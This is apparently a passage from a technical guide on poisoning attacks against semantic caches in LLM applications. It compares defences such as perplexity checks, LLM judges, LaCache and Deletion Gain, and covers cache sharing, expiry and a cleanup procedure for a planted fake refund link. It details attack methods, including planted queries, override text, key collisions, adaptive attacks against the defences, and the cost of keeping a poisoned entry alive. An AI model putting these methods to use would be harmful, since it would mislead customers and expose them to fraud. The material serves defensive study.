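The check by Wu and colleagues asks how probable the stored answer is as a reply to the customer's question. For a question q and an answer y of n tokens, it computes

PPL(y | q) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)),

where P is the probability that a small language model gives each token after the question and the earlier tokens. An answer about Mount Fuji is an improbable reply to "What is the highest mountain in the world?", so its perplexity is high and the cache rejects it. Across the three wordings and both levels of attacker knowledge, F1 ranged from 0.80 to 0.92.

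That test used 100 questions, many of them factual. Answers to open-ended questions are harder to check because many answers are plausible. Wu and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks for the best virtual-reality headset and receives an advertisement for an obscure brand. The shop has the same problem with "Which winter coat do you recommend?"

The check did worse in two later tests. When Zhang and colleagues set it to reject 5% of valid hits, it blocked 41% to 55% of poisoned entries, depending on the attack, but only 1.5% of those planted with a direct request, whose false answers read fluently. In tests by Liang and colleagues, between 41% and 72% of optimised planted queries still produced a hit. The high F1 scores are therefore a poor guide to how the check would perform elsewhere.

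### Asking a model to judge the match

A language model can compare the new query with the cached one and decide whether the cache may reuse the entry. Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-v4-flash vote ten times on each hit. At a 5% false-rejection rate, this blocked 69.5% to 100% of poisoned entries, depending on the attack, but took 4.4 seconds per hit, which can be longer than generating a new answer. A smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, took 47 milliseconds but blocked only 24% and 41% of poisoned entries in the two harder attack classes.

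Showing the judge the stored answer made the results worse. In one dataset, DeepSeek then objected to 30.1% of the valid entries in all ten votes, so no setting could block attacks and keep false rejections to 5%. Some of those answers may have been wrong for reasons unrelated to an attack, in which case the judge was right to object.

*Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) runs the judge in the background, so the current customer doesn't wait for the verdict. An approved match becomes available to later customers. If the judge wrongly approves a share ε of the pairs it sees, and approved matches serve a share p of all queries, the extra errors affect at most εp of queries. With ε = 2% and p = 10%, this limit is 0.2%. An attacker would look for pairs that the judge wrongly approves, so an ε measured on ordinary traffic could be far too low.

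### Regenerating the opening of the answer

An attacker writes the planted query but has less control over the model's reply. *LaCache*, the design by Liang and colleagues, uses this difference:

1. The cache finds a stored query that is similar enough to the new one.
2. A model generates the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer to the new query.
3. The cache compares this opening with the first 20 tokens of the stored answer.
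4. If their similarity reaches a second threshold, which is 0.70 in the main set-up, the customer gets the stored answer. Otherwise the model writes a full new one.

LaCache comes with a guarantee that depends on two assumptions. Let y be the genuine answer, y* the planted one, and d the distance between two embeddings, here 1 minus their cosine similarity. The subscript k marks the first k tokens of an answer, and m is the length of the shorter answer. Two texts more than δ apart pass as the same with a probability of at most p₂. The assumptions are

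d(y, y*) > δ/C (the two answers differ clearly)

d(yₖ, y*ₖ) > ε^(m−k) d(y, y*) (their openings differ nearly as much),

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. Together they imply d(yₖ, y*ₖ) > ε^(m−k) δ/C. This exceeds δ if the opening is long enough that ε^(m−k) is at least C. The check then detects the planted answer with a probability of at least 1 − p₂.

Longer answers may therefore need longer openings. If C were 0.8 and ε were 0.99, 20 tokens would be enough only when the shorter answer had fewer than 42 tokens. In practice, Liang and colleagues found that the distance between 20-token openings averaged 93% to 101% of the distance between the full answers, so the check may also work for longer answers.

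The first assumption is weaker, because a false statement can closely resemble a true one. In one example from the paper, the stored answer gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, and its opening has a similarity of 0.824 to the opening of the genuine answer. In another, the stored answer says water boils at 80 degrees Celsius at sea level, and the similarity is 0.827. Both scores are above 0.70, so by the stated rule LaCache would serve both answers.

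In the main tests, LaCache reduced how often optimised queries that had already produced the planted answer led to a hit, from 80–97% to 0–14%. Planted background was the hardest attack to stop, with 14% of those queries still leading to a hit. The cache kept 93% of valid hits.

Liang and colleagues also tested the check against attackers who know about it. When a program optimised the query against both thresholds, at most 4 of 200 attempts succeeded. A simpler attack, which told the model to write the standard answer in about 40 words and then add the planted statement, succeeded in 34 of 200 attempts (17%). In 29 of those 34, the complete genuine answer came first and often contradicted the planted statement. Liang and colleagues regard such answers as implausible, but an attacker could add "Claim your refund here", with a fake link, to a correct explanation of the refund policy without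 contradicting anything.

One check took 108.5 milliseconds, or 68.6 when a faster component drafted the tokens for the main model to verify. Checking is worthwhile only if it avoids generating enough text. By the paper's estimate, LaCache saves more work than it adds once 1.5% of queries find a match if answers are 128 tokens long, or 48.7% if they are 32 tokens long.

### Thresholds learned from earlier answers

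vCache, by Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2026), learns how close a match each entry needs. As *MVR-cache* (2026) describes it, vCache estimates the probability that the stored answer matches what the model would write for the new query:

Pr(correct | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(s − t))).

Here s is the similarity, t is the similarity at which the probability is 50%, and γ sets how quickly the probability rises. Each entry has its own t and γ. With t = 0.90 and γ = 50, a similarity of 0.95 gives a probability of about 92%.

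To learn these values, the cache sometimes runs the model even though it has a match, and records whether the model's answer agrees with the cached one. The cache doesn't serve an entry until it has such records for it. Under mild assumptions, the probability that a customer gets a correct answer, from the cache or the model, is at least 1 − δ, where the operator chooses δ.

"Correct" here means that the cached answer matches the model's, so the guarantee doesn't cover the model's own mistakes. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache of this type on tasks where the model alone was right only 8% to 38% of the time. Between 62% and 92% of the cache's hits were wrong.

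vCache is designed for accidental mismatches, such as the two coat questions. It might also catch a planted answer, since fresh answers to customers' questions would disagree with it. But an attacker could send questions that make the model repeat the planted answer, and the cache would record each one as an agreement. None of the studies here tests this.

### Salted keys and cluster matching

A *salt* is a secret string that the cache adds to every query before computing its embedding. An attacker who doesn't know the salt can't reproduce the cache's embeddings. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* tested a random five-token salt, which lowered the hit rate of its attack by 8 to 21 percentage points, depending on the cache and the salt's position in the query, but most attacks still worked.

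Zhang and colleagues blocked every key collision by combining a salt with a higher threshold, but the higher threshold alone blocked 95.5%. Salting is less effective against planted queries that contain the customer's question in plain words, because adding the same salt to two similar texts usually leaves them similar.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the method of Afiffy, Fakhr and Maghraby (2026) matches a new query with the centre of a cluster of cached queries instead of with a single cached query. It also relies only on embeddings, so it may fail when a planted query is very close to genuine questions.

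### Deletion Gain and the Answer Check

Zhang and colleagues noticed that each planted query contains a rewrite of the customer's question and a *residual*, extra text that produces the planted answer. In the Samuel Blackwell example, the residual is "1945". The customer's question doesn't contain the residual, so deleting the residual from the stored query should bring that query closer to the question, whereas deleting part of an ordinary paraphrase usually moves it further away.

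The cache doesn't know where the residual is, so it prepares many shortened versions when it stores an entry. It cuts the query into four equal parts and keeps every unbroken run of parts except the whole query, which gives nine versions. It does the same with two-word pieces. *Deletion Gain* is the largest rise in similarity that any shortened version achieves:

DG(k, q) = max cos(E(s), E(q)) − cos(E(k), E(q)).

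Here k is the stored query, q the new one, E(x) the embedding of x, and s ranges over the shortened versions.

A harmless phrase such as "Please tell me" also produces a gain, because the new query may not contain it. The *Answer Check* therefore tests whether the deleted text affected the stored answer y. It uses two measures. Let s* be the shortened version with the largest gain, d* the deleted text, and W(x) the set of words in x without common ones such as "the":

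ADL = cos(E(k), E(y)) − cos(E(s*), E(y))

Echo = the number of words in both W(d*) and W(y) but not in W(q).

ADL, the answer deletion loss, measures how much the deletion lowers the stored query's similarity to its own answer. Echo counts deleted words that reappear in the answer although the customer didn't use them. The cache rejects a hit if

DG > η and (ADL > η_A or Echo ≥ 1),

where η and η_A are thresholds that the operator sets from valid hits.

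For the Blackwell question, the best shortened version is "What date did Samuel Blackwell die,".

- Its similarity to the new query is 0.996, compared with 0.974 for the full stored query. Deletion Gain is 0.022, well above η = 0.0026.
- ADL is 0.016, below η_A = 0.020, so this measure alone would not reject the hit.
- The stored answer gives the date as April 12, 1945. "1945" appears in the deleted text and the answer but not in the customer's question, so Echo is 1.

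The cache rejects the hit, and the model generates a new answer. For the longest-word question, deleting "Please tell me" raises the similarity by 0.048, more than twice as much. But ADL is negative and Echo is 0, so the cache serves the answer. The two checks therefore distinguish this pair, which no single threshold could do.

The search doesn't have to find the exact rewrite. Suppose the rewrite's cosine similarity to the customer's question is higher than the full stored query's by a margin γ, and some shortened version lies within a distance ε of the rewrite. If all embeddings have length 1, moving one by ε changes its cosine similarity to any other by at most ε. The gain, DG, is therefore at least γ − ε, which is positive whenever ε is smaller than γ. The margin isn't guaranteed to be positive, but it was for 98.7% of the planted queries based on the wordings of Wu, Wang and colleagues,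 and for 88.0% of a group of shorter ones.

### Comparison at the same false-rejection rate

Zhang and colleagues compared their check with seven alternatives and set each one to reject about 5% of valid hits. They used about 800 poisoned entries from each of three attack classes:

- *Short planted queries* are about as long as a normal question and written to look like one.
- *Added text* uses the direct request, planted background and override.
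- *Key collisions* use the optimised, often unreadable text of CacheAttack.

The table shows the percentage of poisoned entries that each check blocked. The row for answer perplexity comes from an additional test on the same entries.

| Check | Short planted queries | Added text | Key collisions | Added time per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher similarity threshold | 24.0 | 37.2 | 95.5 | None |
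| Salted keys | 37.5 | 61.4 | 100 | None |
| Perplexity of the answer, given the query | 40.8 | 54.6 | 47.6 | Not reported |
| LaCache | 39.3 | 36.8 | 100 | 108.5 ms |
| Model as judge, ten votes | 72.3 | 69.5 | 100 | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion Gain and Answer Check | 82.0 | 95.6 | 98.2 | 0.02–0.11 ms |

The remaining alternatives were the perplexity of one query given the other, agreement between three embedding models, and a classifier that deletes the end of the query and checks the rest for harmful text. None blocked more than 46% of the entries in either of the first two classes.

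Deletion Gain is fast because the cache computes the shortened embeddings in advance. Storing them takes 11 to 104 kilobytes per entry, or 11 to 104 gigabytes for a cache with a million entries.

On short planted queries, the 95% confidence intervals are 78% to 86% for Deletion Gain and 47% to 80% for the judge. They overlap, so the test doesn't firmly establish that Deletion Gain is more accurate there, though its speed advantage is much clearer.

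The block rates include planted entries that would have failed even without a defence. Only 30.0% of the short planted queries led to a hit with the planted answer when there was no defence, and Deletion Gain and the Answer Check reduced this to 0.6%. The rate fell from 80.2% to 2.6% for added text and from 91.6% to 1.4% for key collisions. The checks therefore stopped about 98% of the short planted queries that would otherwise have succeeded.

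Zhang and colleagues designed both the defence and the short planted queries, which are the hardest of the three classes. They tried to make detection difficult by including questions that fuse the customer's request with the planted text. But each question still adds an instruction such as "answer" followed by the false answer, which suits a check that looks for added text. Other researchers may find attacks that don't follow this structure.

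The results also depend on the embedding model and the data. The table uses e5. With three other models, the check blocked 70.5% to 79.8% of short planted queries. On questions from Quora, it blocked 65.4%, compared with 51.2% for a higher threshold.

### Attackers who know about Deletion Gain

Zhang and colleagues tested five ways an attacker can try to make the residual harder to separate from the question. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

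| Attack | No defence | Deletion Gain and Answer Check |
|---|---|---|
| Put the planted text at the end | 42.0 | 0.0 |
| Scatter it through the question | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Repeat it in several places | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| Revise it after seeing the Deletion Gain scores | 26.2 | 2.5 |
| Optimise it against the customer's exact wording | 58.7 | 8.7 |

Scattering the text weakened the attack so much that it failed even without a defence. In the fourth attack, a model with information about how the check worked wrote 12 versions for each of 200 target questions. The check accepted 1,360 of the versions that matched, but only 17 of those contained the planted answer. Changes that hide the residual from the check usually also weaken its influence on the model.

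These attackers had only two rounds. From the first to the second, the share of matching versions that the check accepted rose from 16.2% to 22.4%, and the share of accepted versions with the planted answer rose from 0.7% to 1.7%. An attacker with more rounds might therefore do better. The last attack in the table is less realistic because the attacker must know exactly how a customer will phrase the question.

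The method can miss two kinds of bad answer. It can't find a residual in an earlier message that the cache key leaves out. It also assumes that the model answers any plain rewording of the question correctly. The shop's accidental "60 days" came from an ordinary question without extra text, so Deletion Gain would probably not catch it.

### Lost hits on real prompts

Zhang and colleagues also ran the check on three collections of prompts without planted answers. At a similarity threshold of 0.90, it rejected 30.6% of hits on 63,796 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. This looks costly, but 84.2% of the hits on these prompts were invalid to begin with, because the two prompts needed different answers. Their rates imply these approximate numbers for every 1,000 hits:

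| Prompts | Valid hits | Valid hits rejected | Invalid hits | Invalid hits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 158 | 8 | 842 | 298 |
| Search queries | 142 | 7 | 858 | 28 |
| Classification tasks | 533 | 31 | 467 | 43 |

On the LMArena prompts, nearly all the hits the check removed were invalid, but so were 544 of the 694 that remained. On search queries, the check removed only about 3% of the invalid hits. Deletion Gain detects added text, and the cache still needs a suitable threshold.

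A team should therefore measure how many of its ordinary cache hits are valid before it adds a defence against attackers. AWS's *Impact and benchmarks* describes a similar test on 63,796 LMArena prompts, which compares cost and accuracy at several thresholds.

Polite phrases can also raise the false-rejection rate. On stored queries with harmless instructions such as "Please answer this question", Deletion Gain alone rejected between 47.7% and 94.3% of valid hits. The Answer Check reduced this to between 5.7% and 12.9%, still above the intended 5%. A team whose customers often write this way should include such queries when it sets the thresholds.

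### What a 5% false-rejection rate costs

Suppose the shop's cache produces a million hits, 100 of them poisoned and the rest valid. The check blocks 82% of the poisoned hits and rejects 5% of the valid ones.

| | Hits | Rejected | Served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 100 | 82 | 18 |
| Valid | 999,900 | 49,995 | 949,905 |

The model has to answer about 50,000 questions again to stop 82 poisoned hits. Only about one rejection in 610 is correct, so the shop shouldn't block accounts or delete entries because of a single rejection.

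The false rejections may still be acceptable, because when the check rejects a valid hit, the customer gets a fresh answer after a short wait. If an answer costs one cent to generate, the false rejections cost about $500, while the remaining hits save about $9,500. The false rejections cost about $6 for each poisoned hit stopped, far less than a customer could lose on a fake refund page. If the poisoned answers were harmless advertisements, the shop might choose a lower false-rejection rate. At 1%, it would recompute about 10,000 valid hits, but the block rate for short planted queries would fall from 82.0% to 57.9%.

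Rejections can also become less frequent over time. After a rejection, the cache stores the new answer under the customer's wording, so the next customer who uses the same words matches that entry exactly. No shortened version can be closer than an exact match, so Deletion Gain can't be positive and the check accepts the stored answer.

The 82 is an average over many poisoned entries. If all 100 poisoned hits came from one entry on a popular question, the check would probably stop nearly all of them or hardly any. The 18 that get through may not all be harmful, because in the tests most of the short planted queries that passed the check didn't produce the planted answer.

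### Which check suits which use

| Use in the shop | Suitable check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed facts, such as the return period | Compare the answer with the shop's policy | Facts for which the shop has no trusted record |
| Common questions from the public | Deletion Gain and the Answer Check | Wrong answers to ordinary questions, and planted text outside the key |
| Questions that look alike but need different answers | Thresholds learned for each entry | The model's own mistakes |
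| Long explanations, where a delay of about 0.1 seconds is acceptable | LaCache | False facts in similar words, and text added after the opening |
| New entries that the shop can review before sharing them | A model as judge, in the background | Pairs chosen to mislead the judge |
| Rare questions with serious consequences | A fresh answer from the model, without the cache | The model's own mistakes |

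Product recommendations need particular care because no trusted record contains a single correct answer. Deletion Gain can still detect an added brand name, but the shop may prefer to generate new recommendations each time.

A team can run several checks in sequence, starting with the one that needs the least computation, but each check adds false rejections. When Liang and colleagues added two query filters to LaCache, it served 87% of valid hits instead of 93%, and the filters stopped no additional attacks.

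## Setting sharing, expiry and deletion rules

Some bad answers will pass any check run on a cache hit. The harm they do depends on who shares the cache, how long it keeps each answer, and how quickly the operator can delete a bad one.

### Four ways to share a cache

A cache can serve every user, one *tenant* (a customer organisation, such as a company that buys uniforms from the shop) or one person. A fourth option is a cache that everyone can read but only a trusted job can write to.

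| Arrangement | Answers a user can get from it | Who can receive a planted answer |
|---|---|---|
| One global cache | Any user's | Every user |
| One cache per tenant | Those of people in the same tenant | The attacker's own tenant |
| One cache per user | The user's own | Only the attacker |
| Global, trusted writers only | Those the job has prepared | Nobody, unless the attacker can influence the job |

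Partitioning a cache by tenant or user works only if the cache key includes an identity that the harness takes from the login. Traefik does this by default, giving each caller a separate partition, and skips the cache for callers it can't identify. Callers share entries only if an operator sets `public: true`.

*From Similarity to Vulnerability* describes partitioning the cache by user as a direct way to stop one user from hijacking another's answers. However, partitioning leaves fewer cached answers to reuse and stores near-identical entries many times. The courier's note could still lead the agent to store a bad answer in the cache of the customer whose order the agent reads, but no other customer would receive that answer.

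Separate caches also protect privacy. Cached replies arrive faster, so anyone who shares a cache can test whether somebody else has sent a certain text. *Where the Savings Go* (2026), a study of prefix caches, points out that separating accounts closes this leak but leaves people who share an account exposed to each other. It also proves that the less a cache may reveal, the less a user can gain from other accounts' entries, and that only the provider keeps the savings if the cache may reveal nothing.

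### Does isolation remove most of the benefit?

Wu, Wang and colleagues object that a semantic cache has to share answers between users to be efficient, because one person rarely asks similar questions. They give no figures for this.

*MeanCache* (Gill, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) keeps a private cache on each user's device. To see whether people repeat themselves enough for this to help, the researchers asked 20 regular ChatGPT users, including professors and graduate students, to run a script on their own histories. The histories went back 332 days on average and held about 27,000 queries. On average, 31% of a participant's queries closely resembled an earlier query by the same person.

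A real private cache would probably serve fewer than that, because two similar queries can need different answers. The 31% also includes matches with any earlier query, so a cache would have to keep its entries for months to reach it.

Measurements across all users are lower. *SCALM* (2024) found that reusing the answer to a similar query would have worked for 4.5% of the queries in MOSS and 7.5% of those in LMSYS, two collections of chatbot conversations. A cache limited to 100 answers had hit rates of 3.8% and 6.4%. On the same traffic, a large enough shared cache can reuse everything that private caches can, and more. The gap must therefore come from differences in the users, the time covered and the definition of "similar", so it doesn't measure what sharing adds.

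Web searches repeat much more. In the search log studied in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026), 30% of queries had no paraphrase in the test data, so no cache could have reused an answer for them. Among queries with at least 20 versions, 96% were reusable. This is close to the 95% expected for a query with exactly 20 versions, since the other 19 can reuse the answer to the first.

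For prefix caches, *CacheSolidarity* (2026) cites earlier work in which 9% to 60% of requests shared a prefix with another request from the same user, and up to 30% shared one with a request from a different user. In one of its own tests, requests shared prefixes only with other users' requests, and isolating users reduced the hit rate to zero.

The objection therefore probably holds for the shop, where a customer may ask about refunds once a year, but not for an assistant that people use every day. None of these semantic-cache figures comes from a comparison of private and shared caches on the same traffic. A team can make that comparison by replaying a month of its own questions against all three kinds of partition and counting the valid hits for each.

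A low hit rate can still be worthwhile. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads*, calculate when a cache saves time on average. Searching a remote database takes about 30 milliseconds for every query, and fetching a stored answer takes another 5. If the model needs 500 milliseconds, the hit rate has to exceed

30 / (500 − 5) = 6.1%.

With a local search that takes 2 milliseconds, a hit rate of 0.4% is enough. Elsewhere the paper puts the minimum for remote databases at 15% to 20%, but its formula gives about 15% only if the model answers in 200 milliseconds. The calculation also leaves out the money each hit saves by avoiding a model call.

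### Letting only trusted jobs write

Traefik suggests using two routes to the same cache. An internal route fills it, and customers use a second route with `readOnly` switched on, so their questions never create entries.

In the shop, a nightly job could ask the agent the 200 most common questions, check its answers against the shop's policies and store those that pass. The agent would reuse these stored answers and generate a new answer to any other question. An attacker could no longer plant an entry by asking a question, although a customer's question could still match the wrong stored answer.

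The job must not copy its questions word for word from the customer log, or it will eventually send the attacker's planted query itself and store the result as trusted. Staff should write the questions or approve their wording.

The shop could combine a read-only cache for questions about its policies with a private cache for each customer's other questions. Order status belongs in neither, because it changes too often.

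### How long current software keeps an answer

With a *fixed expiry*, an entry expires a set time after the cache writes it. With *renewal on use*, every hit restarts that period. Eviction removes entries only when the cache is full, starting with either the oldest (first in, first out, or FIFO) or the least recently used (LRU).

The defaults vary widely. The table draws on Kong's *AI Semantic Cache*, GPTCache's *Manager*, Alibaba Cloud's *Cache*, and the documentation of three products already discussed.

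| Software | How long an answer lasts by default |
|---|---|
| Kong | 5 minutes |
| Alibaba Cloud, exact-match cache | 30 minutes |
| vLLM Semantic Router | 1 hour, or until 1,000 newer entries push it out |
| GPTCache | Until the cache reaches 1,000 entries and removes the 200 least recently used |
| Traefik | For ever |
| Higress plugin | For ever |
| Alibaba Cloud, semantic cache | No expiry setting listed |

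None of these matches the 10 seconds that Wu, Wang and colleagues give for Alibaba. That figure is the plugin's network timeout. In Higress, the expiry setting also belongs to the store for whole answers, usually Redis, and the same page lists no expiry setting for the vector database. An operator who sets an expiry should therefore test whether semantic matches stop when it passes.

GPTCache's documentation confirms the limit of 1,000 entries but gives LRU as the default eviction policy. Wu, Wang and colleagues describe the default as FIFO and based their tests on it. The difference matters for popular questions, as shown below.

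### The trade-off between hits and damage

Suppose queries that match one entry arrive at random at an average rate r, and the cache uses a fixed expiry t. After a query misses and the cache writes its answer, that answer serves rt later queries on average before it expires. The next query then misses, and the cycle starts again. Each cycle has one miss and rt hits, so the share of queries that hit is

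hit share = rt / (1 + rt).

With two matching queries a minute and a 10-second expiry, rt is 2 × 1/6 = 0.33, and the hit share is 0.33 / 1.33 = 25%. With a one-hour expiry, rt is 120 and the hit share is 99%.

| Expiry | Later queries served by one write, at two a minute | Hit share at two a minute | Hit share at one an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.33 | 25% | 0.3% |
| 5 minutes | 10 | 91% | 8% |
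| 30 minutes | 60 | 98% | 33% |
| 1 hour | 120 | 99% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 2,880 | over 99.9% | 96% |

For the busy question, raising the expiry time from five minutes to an hour adds 8 points to the hit share, but a bad write then reaches twelve times as many customers. For the rare question, the same change adds 42 points, and a bad write reaches only one later customer on average.

By the same formula, the target hit share determines how many later queries a bad entry reaches. If the share is h, each write serves h / (1 − h) later queries, regardless of the query rate. That is nine queries at a target of 90% and 99 at a target of 99%. The shop could therefore set a target of 90% and choose each topic's expiry to meet it, which gives 4.5 minutes for the busy question and nine hours for the rare one.

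Sharing changes r. Suppose each customer asks the refund question once a month and the expiry is one hour:

| Who shares the cache | Hit share | Other people's queries that one planted answer serves |
|---|---|---|
| One customer | 0.1% | 0 |
| A tenant of 1,000 people | 58% | about 1.4 |
| 86,400 customers (two questions a minute) | 99% | 120 |

A private cache whose entries expire after an hour would be almost useless here. Private caches need long expiry times, which are also safer than in a shared cache because a planted answer can't spread to other users.

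### Expiry for answers that go out of date

Expiry also limits how long an answer that was correct stays in the cache after the facts change. Wang and colleagues propose different expiry times for different kinds of content. They assume that 2% of technical documentation changes per day and recommend an expiry of hours to a day. For share prices, news and weather, they assume that 80% changes per hour and recommend an expiry of minutes.

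Wang and colleagues give no data for these rates, but the rates can still be used to test their advice. If changes come at a steady pace and hits are spread evenly over an entry's life, a one-day expiry for documentation leaves about 1% of hits out of date, and a one-week expiry about 7%. A five-minute expiry for the fast-changing content still leaves about 6% out of date, so by their own rate it doesn't prevent stale share prices, contrary to what they write.

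The shop knows when its return period changes, so it shouldn't wait for cached answers to expire. Because its cache key includes the configuration, a new version number for the returns policy immediately makes all the old answers unreachable.

### What it costs to keep a planted answer alive

A short expiry limits how long one injection lasts, but the attacker can send the planted query again. Wu, Wang and colleagues estimate that keeping the entry in a cache with a 10-second expiry takes about 8,600 requests a day, which comes to about $0.90 at 1,000 tokens each and Alibaba's prices. A one-hour expiry takes 24 requests a day, and the Higress default of no expiry takes only one request in total. In the shop, the attacker pays nothing because the shop pays for its agent's model calls.

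Under a fixed expiry, resending the planted query before its entry expires has no effect, because the query hits that entry and writes nothing. The attacker has to resend it after the entry expires and before the next customer asks. If customers ask two questions a minute, an attacker who always resends it three seconds after an expiry sends it before a customer asks about 90% of the time. When a customer asks first, the cache stores a good answer until that entry expires.

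Under these assumptions, about 90% of customers receive the planted answer with a one-hour expiry, and about 70% with a 10-second expiry. The shorter expiry is more useful for detecting the attacker. With a one-hour expiry, the attacker needs only 24 near-identical requests a day, which are hard to find in a log. A 10-second expiry raises that to thousands, which are easy to find even if they come from several accounts.

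A cache limited by size evicts entries sooner when traffic is heavier. Wu, Wang and colleagues simulated 500 users who together send about two requests a second. If every request misses, a FIFO cache of 1,000 entries replaces its contents in about nine minutes, so the attacker needs about 160 requests a day to keep a poisoned entry in the cache. They found that the attacker needs fewer requests when the cache is larger and more when traffic is heavier.

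### Why renewal on use favours a popular poisoned entry

With renewal on use, the victims keep the entry alive. It expires only if no matching query arrives for a whole period t. For random arrivals, the average number of hits before such a gap is

e^(rt) − 1.

At two queries a minute and a five-minute period, rt is 10 and the result is about 22,000 hits over more than a week. A fixed expiry of five minutes would have expired the entry after 10 hits. With a one-hour period, the entry would in practice never expire while traffic stayed at that level. Real traffic falls at night, so some entries would expire sooner.

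LRU eviction has the same weakness. Under GPTCache's documented default, a planted refund answer stays cached as long as customers keep asking about refunds, without further effort from the attacker. The FIFO estimates therefore overstate the attacker's effort for popular questions. A team can keep LRU for managing space, but every entry also needs a maximum age that cache hits can't extend.

### Lifetimes for agent state

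Failed attempts, checkpoints and memories need limits too. No study covered here compares lifetimes for them, so the values below are judgements made for the shop.

| State | Lifetime | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary error, such as a 503 | Until the lookup works again, or the customer's next message | It says nothing about the database now |
| Rejected call and its error | Until the task ends | The agent needs them only to correct the call |
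| Checkpoint | Until the task ends, and never longer than the payment service remembers idempotency keys | Resuming later could repeat a refund |
| Session history | 30 days, with old tool results marked as out of date | Customers may come back during the return period |
| Saved preference | 90 days after the customer last stated it | Reading a memory doesn't confirm it |
| Material from a blocked attempt | 30 days in quarantine, for auditors only | The model should never see it again |

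The limit on checkpoints matters because idempotency keys expire. The service in *Agent-First Tool API* recognises them for only 24 hours. If the shop's bank did the same and the harness resumed a two-day-old checkpoint, the bank would treat the old refund request as new and pay again.

The closest evidence on how long to keep memories comes from the MemoryDojo tests by Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues. With one memory system, agents still often obeyed planted text when memory also held about 50 harmless conversations, so a team can't rely on other memories to keep agents from following a bad one. But time in the tests was measured in sessions rather than days, so the results don't suggest a particular lifetime.

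Summaries can keep content past any expiry limit. If the agent condenses a 29-day-old conversation into a new note, the old content's age is counted from the note's date. A summary or lesson should therefore expire when the oldest item it draws on would have expired, and keep that item's source label.

### Removing a bad answer

If an attacker plants the fake refund page in a cache without expiry at 09:00 and a customer complains at 15:00, about 720 customers will have received the link, assuming two questions a minute. A one-hour expiry would limit a single injection to about 120 customers, but an attacker who kept repeating the injection could still reach about 650. Finding the entry sooner reduces the number in both cases, so the shop should also put its most common questions to the agent every hour and check each link in the replies against its own list of addresses.

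Once someone has found the entry, the clean-up has seven steps:

1. **Stop writes and reads.** Read-only mode isn't enough, because Traefik then still serves existing entries, including the planted one. In Higress, the gateway can add the header `x-higress-skip-ai-cache: on` to every request, which stops both. The shop then saves a copy of the cache and the logs as evidence.
2. **Trace related entries.** The shop searches by the account that wrote the entry, by source label and by time. It also searches all stored answers for the fake address, since the attacker may have used several accounts and poisoned other topics. GPTCache can store a creation time and a session ID with each entry, but the harness has to record which account the session belongs to.
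3. **Delete every copy.** GPTCache keeps texts and embeddings in separate stores and can mark an entry as deleted before removing it. Higress looks in its answer store first and then in the vector database, so both need cleaning. Traefik keeps streamed and unstreamed answers apart, and the attacker may have planted one of each.
4. **Clean what the agent derived from it.** In 720 transcripts, the fake address now appears as the agent's own words. If one of those customers writes "Any news?", the model may repeat it. The harness replaces the answer with a correction in transcripts and checkpoints, and deletes any summaries and memories that drew on it.
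5. **Replay test queries.** With writes still off, a test account turns cache reads back on and asks the refund question in its original wording and in several others, with and without streaming. The shop searches the replies for the fake address and compares them with fresh answers from the model.
6. **Reopen with good answers in place.** The shop loads reviewed answers to its popular questions, which help to block new planted queries, before it lets customers' questions create entries again. It also closes the attacker's accounts and, if it can, moves those topics to the read-only cache.
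7. **Notify the people who received it.** This can start as soon as step 2 has produced a list, because some customers may have entered their card details. The shop should write to them by email rather than in the chat, name the fake address and tell them to contact their bank.

The last step depends on records the shop must already have kept. GPTCache's reporting function takes the customer's question, the matching stored question, the entry's ID, the answer and the similarity, but not the user. Alibaba Cloud lets operators search only for cache hits that occur after they activate its log service. The harness should therefore log the account and entry ID with every cached reply, and keep that log at least as long as the longest-lived entry.

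The same procedure works for the accidental "60 days" answer, except that there is no attacker to block. The search in step 2 starts from the retry or fallback that produced the answer and covers other answers the same model generated during the same outage. The message to customers is harder to write because the shop has to decide whether to honour the 60 days it promised.
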